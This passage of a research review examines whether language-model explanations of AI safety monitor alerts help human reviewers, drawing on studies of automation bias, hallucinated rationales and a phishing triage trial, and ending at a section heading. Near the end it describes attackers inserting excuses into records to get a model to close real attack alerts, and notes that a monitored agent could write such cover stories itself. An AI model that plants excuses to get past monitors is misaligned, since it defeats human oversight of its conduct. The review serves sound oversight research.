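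Explanations from another company's model that had given the same answer were nearly as useful as a model's own. Claude's own explanations gave a gain of 30.2%, and other models' explanations of Claude's answers gave 28.0%. For the GPT-5 family, the figures were 35.9% and 31.7%. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its decisions that other models lack, but any capable language model could provide most of the gain. This supports using separate narrators when the monitor is itself a language model. The result probably doesn't extend to probes, which may react to a text for less obvious reasons.

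*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared reasoning written before an answer with explanations written afterwards, using GPT-4 and other older models. Both helped observers predict the models' behavior by almost the same amount. A weaker observer's accuracy rose by 30.2 percentage points with the earlier reasoning and by 31.5 with the later explanations, and a stronger observer's rose by 14.9 and 15.6. Human participants also predicted better with explanations. An explanation written too late to influence an answer can therefore still be informative about it.

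### LeanGuard and the case against reasoning

Writing out reasoning makes a classifier slow and takes a lot of computation, so it needs to bring some benefit. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two versions of the same small language model on 127,465 labelled conversations, one to write reasoning and then a verdict, and the other to write only the verdict. The reasoning version scored 81.35 and the verdict-only version scored 81.42 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines how much harm a classifier catches with how many of its flags are right. Na's own classifier, LeanGuard, writes no text and scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning classifier.

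Na argues that a reasoning classifier's written reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already formed. When Na had a classifier redo its reasoning several times and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also used a probe on the classifier's activations, and its confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict.

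The resampling result fits Na's account, but it fits equally well with a classifier whose verdict depends entirely on its reasoning. A student who multiplies 17 by 24 on ten different days may use different working each time but should always get 408, even though the answer depends on the working. Likewise, sound reasoning from the same policy and transcript should lead to the same verdict nearly every time.

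Resampling also draws only on reasoning that the classifier would naturally write, most of which may support the same verdict. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could ask the same classifier for a verdict without reasoning, or make it continue from reasoning for the opposite verdict, as Han and colleagues did. Majority voting also hides some disagreement, because a classifier that finds a violation in six of ten runs gets the same verdict as one that finds it in all ten.

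The probe result is more direct evidence because it concerns what the model represents before it finishes reasoning. But an early leaning isn't yet a verdict, and sound reasoning would often confirm it. If 0.67 is an average over many inputs, individual cases could also have moved in opposite directions during the reasoning.

Na's best evidence, the comparison of the two trained versions, shows that a small classifier can learn to do without written reasoning on standard benchmarks. It doesn't show that written reasoning has no effect on the verdicts of a classifier trained to reason. The benchmarks may also be too easy for reasoning to help. A single weighted sum of LeanGuard's internal features already separates harmful from harmless content well, and Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that take several steps to apply. Judging whether an agent misled an engineer over a long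 task may well be such a case.

For a review queue, the more worrying result concerns false alarms. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless content, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful content and the reasoning classifier only 10.1%. The reasoning classifier's scores bunch up near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to rank the likely violations. If 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, about 4% of LeanGuard's flags would be true, compared with 1% of the reasoning classifier's. (The two also differ in architecture, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gap.)

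Na accepts that readable reasons help someone auditing a decision, and suggests adding a written rationale to LeanGuard's verdict only on request. But that rationale would again come from a separate model, which has only the text and a label to work from.

Another option is to design the classifier so that its reasons must affect the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues evaluated a procedure in which a language-model judge first writes notes on each criterion, citing passages. The notes are then locked, and the judge scores using only them. If the judge leans toward a verdict early, that could still influence which passages it cites.

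### Invented evidence

Reasons that influence a verdict can still be false. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, measured how often this happens when models judge whether memes are harmful. They used four collections of memes, about COVID-19, American politics, women, and LGBTQ+ Pride. One language model took each explanation, set aside the opinions, and split the descriptions into single facts, such as "the man is wearing a Santa hat". A second model looked at the image and marked each fact as supported or unsupported. (The hat was in fact a red-and-white checked bonnet.)

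The table gives simple averages over the four collections for two sizes of the model Qwen2.5-VL. The direct prompt asks the model to describe the meme, explain whether it is harmful and give a verdict. The other methods add more elaborate procedures.

| Method | Correct verdicts, 7B model (%) | Unsupported facts, 7B model (%) | Correct verdicts, 32B model (%) | Unsupported facts, 32B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
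| Direct prompt | 63.7 | 23.3 | 63.2 | 25.5 |
| U-CoT+ (turns the meme into text first) | 65.4 | 30.3 | 68.3 | 35.7 |
| MIND (debate between agents) | 65.8 | 24.6 | 69.1 | 36.5 |
| ALARM (derives its own detection cues) | 65.9 | 25.6 | 65.9 | 25.5 |
| Visual CoT (crops one region) | 64.8 | 23.3 | 65.7 | 25.7 |
| DyFo (searches for visual cues) | 65.0 | 25.2 | 66.1 | 27.4 |
| ZoomEye (explores a tree of crops) | 62.9 | 29.1 | 63.4 | 39.3 |
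| Thyme (trained to edit images) | 74.2 | 23.6 | not reported | not reported |
| DeepEyes (trained to zoom in) | not reported | not reported | 73.6 | 30.2 |

No method clearly produced fewer unsupported facts than the direct prompt, and methods with more accurate verdicts didn't necessarily give better-supported evidence. DeepEyes was right about 10 percentage points more often than the direct prompt, but more of its facts were unsupported. With the direct prompt, an average of 26% of the facts from Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model, were still unsupported. Most methods were worse at describing details and relationships than at identifying the people and objects present. Safety judgments often depend on those details and relationships, such as who is attacking whom.

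An "unsupported" claim can still be true. One explanation correctly named Chris Barrie as the actor who plays Rimmer in the comedy *Red Dwarf*, but this counted as invented because the image contained no credits. The fact-checking model presumably also made some mistakes.

Correct verdicts also came with unsupported facts. On the COVID-19 memes, 78.9% of Thyme's verdicts were right and 28.6% of its facts were unsupported. Even if every fact behind the wrong verdicts was unsupported, those facts would account for only 21.1 of the 28.6 percentage points. The other 7.5 must come from explanations of correct verdicts, so at least 9% of the facts in those explanations were unsupported.

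A classifier can also give the wrong reason for a correct verdict, even when it gets every visual fact right. Wang and colleagues looked at explanations without invented facts and compared the stated harm with human labels. When Qwen3.5-27B correctly called a meme harmful, it named the wrong target, type of harm or stance in 18% to 41% of cases, depending on the collection. Some of these labels are debatable, but a reviewer who acts on the reason as well as the verdict could still address the wrong problem.

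False alarms are the most relevant case for a queue in which most flags are wrong. When Qwen3.5-27B read a harmless meme as harmful with the direct prompt, a language model judged that reading indefensible in 11% to 19% of cases. With MIND's debate between agents, the share was above 50% in all four collections. More deliberation evidently doesn't always stop a model from inventing a reason.

Wang and colleagues then trained a 7B model to ground its explanations in the image. The training rewarded correct verdicts and supported facts. It also compared each explanation written using tools such as cropping with one written without tools, adding a bonus if the first had clearly more supported facts and a penalty if it had clearly fewer. The share of unsupported facts fell from 19–27% with the direct prompt to 2–6%, while accuracy stayed close to Thyme's. Without the tool comparison, the same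 training left 10–18% of facts unsupported, so the comparison accounts for much of the improvement.

The result is impressive, but the reward used the same counting procedure as the test, so the model may partly have learned to score well on that procedure. The score is also a proportion, so a model can raise it by describing less and keeping to the obvious, and the paper reports that the explanations did become more concise. A separate score for interpreting the harm correctly rose from 75.9 to 86.0 on the memes about women, but only from 76.6 to 76.8 on the political ones.

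Grounding of this kind makes the evidence in an explanation more accurate without establishing that the evidence produced the verdict.

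## How explanations change what readers believe

A fluent explanation makes an alert more believable whether the alert is true or false. How much the explanation should change a reviewer's mind depends on how explanations of true alerts compare with explanations of false ones, which the reviewer can't learn from a single alert.

### What a convincing narration is worth

In the queue described earlier, 90 of the 1,089 flags are true, so the odds that a given flag is true are about 1 to 11, a probability of 8%. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the reviewer has read a narration:

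posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a narration is the chance that a true flag would get such a narration, divided by the chance that a false flag would. If the narrator writes something convincing for 90% of true flags and 90% of false ones, the ratio is 1, and a reviewer who reads a convincing narration should still give the flag an 8% chance of being true. If the narrator is convincing for 80% of true flags and only 40% of false ones, the ratio is 2, and a convincing narration raises the probability to 15%. A weak narration, which in that case accompanies 20% of true flags and 60% of false ones, lowers the probability to 3%. A narration would need a ratio of about 11 to raise the probability to 50%.

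Better writing doesn't necessarily help readers tell true flags from false ones. If a more eloquent model's explanations convinced readers of 95% of true flags and 90% of false ones, the ratio between those rates would be barely above 1. A convincing explanation from that model would then be weaker evidence that a flag is true than one from a clumsier model with a higher ratio.

No published experiment appears to have measured this ratio for narrated safety alerts, but experiments on other tasks have recorded how often people accept an AI's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the reader's acceptance, which measures how strongly a third person should treat that acceptance as evidence that the AI is right. The ratio also depends on the reader's own knowledge, so the effect of an explanation is how much the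 ratio changes when the reader gets one.

### Readers accept more answers, right and wrong

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from a fictional AI system, which was right half the time. The answers included a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers got explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why they were correct, which resembles asking a language model to explain a monitor's false alarm.

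| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 0.94 |
| Links | 73.4 | 68.2 | 1.08 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 | 1.04 |

Two of the ratios are below 1 because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones. The sizes of the ratios therefore mean little outside this experiment, but the changes in them are more useful. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. They raised the ratio slightly when there were no links and lowered it slightly when links were included.

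Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Responses with an explanation but no links averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question after seeing a wrong answer, from 65% without an explanation or links to 28% with an explanation.

Even a neutrally worded explanation can make people follow an AI more often. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a pupil passed a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy was about the same in all the groups. People followed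 the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, while the extremely persuasive ones seemed to put some readers off. In an exploratory analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. This happened even though participants learned after every case whether they had been correct, which a reviewer who closes an alert may never find out.

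Giving the language model accurate information about the decision doesn't solve the problem either. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju studied 306 people who judged loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice. Another could also use a dashboard with SHAP values and four other kinds of explanation, and two groups used the same tools through a scripted chat. A fifth group talked to GPT-4, which could run the tools and explain the results in prose.

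| Explanation | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong (%) | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 35 | 62 |
| Dashboard | 29 | 50 | 65 |
| Scripted chat | 23 | 60 | 67 |
| Scripted chat about the user's own criteria | 26 | 52 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 11 | 48 | 63 |

People who talked to GPT-4 gave up a right answer nearly nine times out of ten. The drop from 29% with the dashboard to 11% with GPT-4 is statistically significant, while the differences in overall accuracy are not. GPT-4's users were also worse than those with the other tools at naming the features that mattered most to the AI. (He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the rest of the study, so this comparison is less firmly planned than the others.)

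According to Marusich and colleagues, Martens and colleagues found in 2025 that people understood a model's reasoning much better from prose stories based on SHAP values than from the raw values. The stories didn't change how often people agreed with the model.

### Empty reasons and the feeling of understanding

In an experiment published by Ellen Langer and colleagues in 1978, someone asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, and 94% agreed if the person said they were in a rush. The reason "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, persuaded 93%. With twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none. People seem to examine a reason more closely when agreeing is more inconvenient, so reviewers may also examine explanations of alerts more closely when they have serious decisions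 to make.

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overrate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and lower their ratings after trying to explain step by step how the devices work. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It may have caused the over-reliance in the loan experiment by He and colleagues, who suggested this but didn't test it.

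*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. It gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. The students were right 37% of the time alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation, either a paragraph from a language model or a heat map, left accuracy almost unchanged, at 49%. The students' confidence stayed flat when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. The rise was statistically significant, but both the rise and the group were small. A similar rise would be a bad sign among people who review monitor alerts, because a confident reviewer has less reason to open the transcript.

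### Arguments for and against

The experiment most similar to explaining a monitor's alerts tested arguments that a language model wrote for an answer it had been given. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The 125 participants had finished high school, so most could follow the science but not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, another model's argument that the answer was correct, or that model's arguments for and against the answer.

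| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Ratio | Share of accepted answers that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 1.11 | 47.3 |
| Argument for | 74.0 | 58.0 | 1.28 | 43.9 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 1.29 | 43.6 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 1.39 | 41.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 1.44 | 40.9 |

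Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". One-sided arguments did persuade people, raising the share of all answers accepted from 57% to 66%. But "not informative" is stronger than the data support, because people who saw no explanation had a larger share of misplaced trust than people who saw any kind of explanation.

The sample is also too small to show that explanations helped. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so each acceptance rate has a sampling error of around five percentage points. Chance could easily explain the difference between 54.2% and 58.0%, or between 54.2% and 46.9%. The main results are reported without significance tests.

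Arguments for and against did best on the ratio, and there is good reason to expect the same from a narrator. A model that has to argue both sides must look for innocent explanations, which gives the reviewer objections they might not have thought of. But half the answers in the experiment were wrong, so two arguments of equal weight roughly matched the true odds. In a queue where only 8% of flags are true, balanced arguments could make a typical flag seem much more likely to be true than it is.

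Whether an explanation does more good than harm also depends on the mix of true and false cases. Suppose reviewers of the 1,089 flags accepted them at the rates in the table. Without explanations, they would accept 54 true flags and 541 false ones. With one-sided arguments, they would accept 67 and 579, a gain of about 12 true flags but also 38 more false ones. One-sided arguments raised the accuracy of people's judgments from 54% to 58% in the experiment, but they would lower it from 47% to 45% on these flags. With arguments for and against, reviewers would accept 61 true flags and 469 false ones, which is more true flags and fewer false ones than without explanations.

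Real reviewers who know that most flags are false would accept far fewer of them, so only the direction of these changes matters. A company might also think that catching one more true case is worth accepting three more false ones. But it can't assume that an explanation that improves decisions in an experiment with equal numbers of true and false flags will also improve them in a queue where most flags are false.

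Reviewers' preferences would be a poor basis for choosing between explanations. Participants called the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, more than any other kind. When they found R1's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. Palod and colleagues think the reasoning participants found unhelpful mostly accompanied wrong answers, so the confusing text may have been a useful warning.

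### Experiments in which explanations helped

Cohen and colleagues, who found no benefit from explanations in visual puzzles, also report the best result for explanations. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. Students who saw only the answers got 48.5% of the questions right. Those who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations got 72.5%, more than the AI's own 60%. With explanations written by human experts, students got only 55.5%.

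ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students both accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. Students who saw explanations accepted 89% of the right answers, compared with 63% for those who saw none. They corrected 48% of the wrong answers, compared with 28%, which still left more than half uncorrected. With explanations, students accepted right answers at least 1.7 times as often as wrong ones, a higher ratio than any in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues. The effect was large and clearly significant, although each group had only 20 students.

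The results were quite different for another 100 students, who solved visual puzzles. Those who saw a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5%. This is weak evidence for showing probabilities instead of explanations, because the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The explanations and probabilities also came from two different AI systems, and one system's errors may have been easier to spot. Overall accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5% in every group that had AI help, with no significant differences.

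Greco and colleagues found that explaining why an email looked suspicious cut the share of people who clicked through a phishing warning from 20.8% to 11.8%. *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* (Cau, Desolda and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether language models could write such explanations as well as experts. The 750 participants thought they were trying out a new email program. Their inbox held fourteen messages, including two phishing attempts and one genuine message that also set off a warning.

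The language models' warnings did about as well as the experts'. Click-through rates on the phishing links ranged from about 7% with one set of Claude's explanations to 15% with one set of Llama's, and the differences from the expert-written warnings weren't significant. Participants found Llama's warnings easier to understand than the experts', but this didn't make them click less.

The false warning gives a less flattering picture. When a language model's explanation listed suspicious features, 11% of people clicked through the true warnings and 14% clicked through the false one. When it described what would have made the email safe, the figures were 12% and 10%. People therefore obeyed true and false warnings at almost the same rate, with ratios of 1.04 and 0.98. This is a good outcome for phishing, where obeying a false warning costs someone one link. A reviewer who believed alerts as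 readily would uphold hundreds of false accusations. (The comparison rests on a single false warning, and the text of that email's link really didn't match its destination, so the mistake was hard to spot.)

The researchers checked the texts by hand and rejected language models that invented evidence, so participants never saw the kind of confabulation that an unchecked narrator might produce. They also rejected Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Pro because neither could be made to explain the false warning. This was reasonable, since the experiment needed a text for every warning. For an alert queue, however, a model that refuses to explain false alarms would be ideal. If a narrator refused to explain half of the false flags and none of the true ones, the presence of a narration alone would have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the flag being true.

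### Whether readers can check

Differences in how easily people can check the AI's output could reconcile these results. Liu and Gao cite research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A student can compare each step of a logical argument with the text of the question. Checking a paragraph about a visual puzzle is harder because the student has to picture the shapes from the written description. Even with a sensible explanation, nobody can confirm from a short profile that a stranger earns more than a certain amount.

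The hypothesis fits the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, but the results could also have arisen because the logic explanations were better. Those explanations came from a newer model than the ones for the visual puzzles.

The exam experiment allows a rough test of the hypothesis within a single task, because participants rated how well they knew each problem. One-sided arguments raised accuracy from 47% to 61% among people who thought they could solve the problem with more time, but only from 47% to 51% among people who couldn't solve it. They didn't help people who already knew the answer (80% to 77%). The hypothesis predicts this pattern, because the middle group can follow an argument but still needs one. However, the subgroups are small, and R1's full reasoning helped people who couldn't solve the problem almost as much as it helped the middle group.

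Kim and colleagues found more direct signs that people accept fewer wrong answers when they can check them. Links alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68%. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Readers can notice such contradictions without outside knowledge, but a better language model's explanations for wrong answers would probably contain fewer of them.

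Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked still got only 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links and didn't click. That difference may partly reflect that people who click are more careful anyway.

Explanations may also discourage checking. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren let people open the evidence behind an AI's verdict on a factual claim. People used the evidence less when the AI explained its verdict in ordinary language, although they went back to it when the explanation seemed weak or flawed. This is sensible if bad explanations are easy to recognise. But when a monitor's false flag comes with a polished explanation, the reviewer has little reason to open the evidence, even though that is when they need it most.

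Verifying one claim in an explanation can also mislead reviewers about the rest. A reviewer who finds the two skipped tests in the payment transcript may well also trust the narrator's claims about the score and the agent's motive, though finding the tests confirms neither.

The acceptance rates in these experiments would not reveal such a mistake, because they measure whether people accepted an answer, not whether they believed the reasons for it. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) calls for research that separates trust in a model's output from trust in its explanation. Readers seem to have trouble judging whether to trust an explanation. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which, when unfaithful explanations appeared on their own, people rated the responses as no less trustworthy than responses with genuine explanations.

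Even a detail that the reviewer has confirmed is evidence of misconduct only if it is more common in true flags than in false ones. Suppose 8% of the flags on coding agents are true, and skipped tests appear in 30% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. Finding skipped tests then raises the probability of misconduct from 8% to 21%. If honest agents skip tests just as often but mention it in their reports, finding skipped tests leaves the probability at 8%, and the reviewer has to check whether the agent told the engineer about them.

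## How trained reviewers act on explained alerts

Most participants in those experiments were students or members of the public. People who review AI safety alerts are trained, and their decisions have consequences. No published study appears to have measured how they respond when a language model explains an alert, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of pilots, security analysts, physicians and programmers.

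### Errors of omission and commission

Research on automation bias began in aviation, as computers took over more cockpit work. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it, or even though other information contradicts it.

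In one experiment, 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on target with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed 2.44. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges on the same screen contradicted them.

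The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Students without the aid did better only on the twelve events that it missed or got wrong, though *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the journal article on the experiment, emphasises this result. Blind trust in the aid did not cause the students' errors. On average, students thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

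In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found no benefit from having them work in pairs, telling them they must verify the aid's directives, or adding the word "Verify" to each directive. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but it didn't reduce omission errors. Among professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that those who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

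Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it doesn't. A system can affect one more than the other. If many alarms are false, for instance, people respond to fewer of them and more slowly, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

A language model's explanation can encourage a reviewer to act by presenting a flag as misconduct, or to relax by attributing it to a harmless sample email. An experiment on these explanations therefore needs to include both false accusations and false reassurances.

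### Microsoft's phishing trial

The closest experiment to a review queue for AI alerts is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested an AI agent that Microsoft sells to security teams. In the experiment, 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Five of the 25 were malicious.

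The control group of 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The "Aware" group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a text file with its reasons. The five emails that the agent called malicious came first in their queue. These analysts knew that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. A "Blind" group of 59 saw the emails in the same kind of order as the Aware group, but without the verdicts or reasons.

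The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create false verdicts. Each analyst's queue included one attack labeled "not malicious" and one harmless email labeled "malicious". Each false verdict came with a plausible explanation that could not be faithful, because the agent had written it about another email. For an attack that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, the analyst saw the agent's explanation for clearing a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

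| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong decisions, control group (%) | Wrong decisions, Aware group (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 18 | 12 | 0.367 |
| Harmless | Malicious (false) | 48 | 54 | 0.568 |
| Malicious | Not malicious (false) | 17 | 46 | 0.001 |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 35 | 14 | 0.009 |

Analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed 17% of the same kind of attacks. When the agent wrongly flagged harmless emails as malicious, the error rate rose by only six percentage points, which could easily be chance. The agent's correct "not malicious" verdicts were valuable, because the control group wrongly called more than a third of those harmless emails malicious.

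Bono concludes that analysts were not accepting the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them, partly because the Aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group did. But most of those emails were at the front of the Aware group's queue, where analysts may have worked more slowly because the task was new. Even if the analysts did check the verdicts, they still accepted more than half of the false ones.

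The difference between the two kinds of mistake is also less certain than it appears in the table. With about 50 analysts in each group and one email of each kind per analyst, the effect of a false accusation could be anywhere from −13 to +25 points. The effect of a false reassurance was 23 points larger, but the standard error of that gap is about 13 points by a rough calculation, so the gap falls just short of statistical significance. Given the accuracy figures, a sensible analyst would also trust a "not malicious" verdict more than a "malicious" one.

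Bono calculated that analysts who reviewed only the emails the agent called malicious would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. This assumes that 12% of emails are malicious, as in the original collection, and that the agent makes no mistakes. If 20% are malicious and the agent has 80% precision and recall, the figure falls to 3.1 times, with no significant change in the share of attacks caught. Between 78% and 87% of the gain came from not reading the emails the agent had cleared, and the rest came from the agent's verdicts, reasons and accuracy figures.

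The trial can't show how much of the effect came from the explanations, because the Aware group received the verdict, reasons, queue order and accuracy figures together. The reasons were also in a separate file that some analysts may never have opened. The Blind group's error rates would have helped isolate the effect of queue order, but the paper doesn't report them. The wrongly cleared attacks came from a pool of only ten emails. Microsoft was also testing its own product.

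### Skill and readiness to accuse

An analyst who misses more attacks may have become worse at telling attacks from harmless emails, or may require more evidence before calling an email malicious. Signal detection theory separates the two explanations. It assumes that each email arouses some amount of suspicion. The amounts for harmless emails follow a bell curve, and those for attacks follow another with a higher average. The analyst calls an email malicious if the suspicion exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

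Let H be the share of attacks that analysts call malicious and F the share of harmless emails that they call malicious. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two curves, and c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between them:

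d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means analysts distinguish attacks from harmless emails better. A negative c means they lean toward answering "malicious", and a positive c means they lean toward "not malicious". The values below were calculated from the published percentages; Bono does not report them. They cover only the emails the agent called "not malicious".

| | Control group | Aware group |
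|---|---|---|
| H | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| F | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| z(H) | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| z(F) | −0.39 | −1.08 |
| d′ | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| c | −0.28 | +0.49 |

The analysts mainly became more willing to say "not malicious". Their criterion shifted a lot, while discriminability fell by an amount well within sampling error. If the Aware group's d′ had stayed at 1.34 while its rate of false accusations fell to 14%, it would still have missed about 40% of the attacks. The changed criterion therefore accounts for about 23 of the 29 extra percentage points of missed attacks.

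The agent gave the same verdict on all of these emails, so the verdict couldn't help anyone pick out the attack among them. An explanation could have helped, for instance by containing a detail that didn't match the email, and this would have raised d′. There is no sign that the explanations helped in this way. But Bono had chosen the false explanations to fit, and an agent's own reasons for a wrong verdict might contain more clues.

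The change in criterion was not necessarily a mistake. Part of the analysts' pay depended on a score that gave four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly identifying a harmless email. Agreeing with the agent every time would have earned 35 points out of 40. At the published rates, the Aware group averaged about 33 and the control group about 29, so by that standard the analysts accepted too few of the agent's verdicts.

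On the emails that the agent cleared, the Aware group did better than the control group only if catching an attack is worth less than about 14 times as much as correctly clearing a harmless email. A company might well value catching a saboteur more than that.

### When the language model clears a real attack

The harm from false reassurance also depends on how often a language model gives it. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the models closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed a real attack. Every event they cited was in the alert, and in alerts about real attacks, 56% to 68% of the cited events belonged to the attack itself. A reviewer who checked the citations would have found real events, even when the conclusion was wrong.

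Attackers could get more alerts closed by adding cover stories. In one test, an attacker could change text in the records, such as the stated justification for an action, and try again after seeing the model's verdict. Within eight attempts, the smaller of the two models closed 56% of the attacks that it had at first sent to analysts. The successful text gave ordinary excuses, such as a note that a debugger was "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix". (SRE, or site reliability engineering, teams keep services running.) The stronger model, Gemini 4, closed 17% after one attempt and no more after that. An AI agent writes much of the transcript that its narrator reads, so it may supply similar excuses without any outside attacker.

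Combining these results with Microsoft's trial gives a rough estimate of how many incidents reviewers would miss, although the alerts were different. Suppose a narrator wrongly clears 36% of real incidents, the share of attack alerts that Gemini 4 closed, but reviewers still see every case. If reviewers miss 46% of the wrongly cleared incidents and 12% of the others, they miss about 24 out of 100 overall, compared with about 18 for analysts without the agent. At these miss rates, a narrator would reduce missed incidents only if it wrongly cleared fewer than about one in six real incidents.

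### What security analysts want from explanations

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres, which handle companies' security alerts, and interviewed 24 analysts for *Too Much to Trust?*. Participants were willing to accept AI outputs even when the system was less accurate, as long as the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. They also preferred explanations with plenty of context to bare results on a dashboard.

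These are stated preferences, and the analysts might behave differently with a real alert. But the preferences are a little worrying, because an explanation can seem relevant and well supported without being faithful, as in the payment case.

Interviews by the doctoral researcher Raghvendra Singh suggest that explanations could also influence decisions because reviewers may have to justify what they decide. The 32 professionals he interviewed worried about whether they could defend a decision to auditors, lawyers or regulators, as well as whether the AI was right. Some organisations require formal documentation when someone overrides the AI, according to the University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, an account of the interviews that was written by AI and edited by staff. A reviewer who agrees with the AI's explanation can copy its reasons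 into the record instead of writing new ones, which makes agreement easier even for a reviewer who has doubts.

Singh also found that explanations can add work. Analysts had fewer alerts to sort through, but each came with confidence scores and evidence that took effort to interpret. A company that adds explanations to save reviewers' time may therefore save less than it expects if reviewers check the text properly.

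### Physicians with faulty advice

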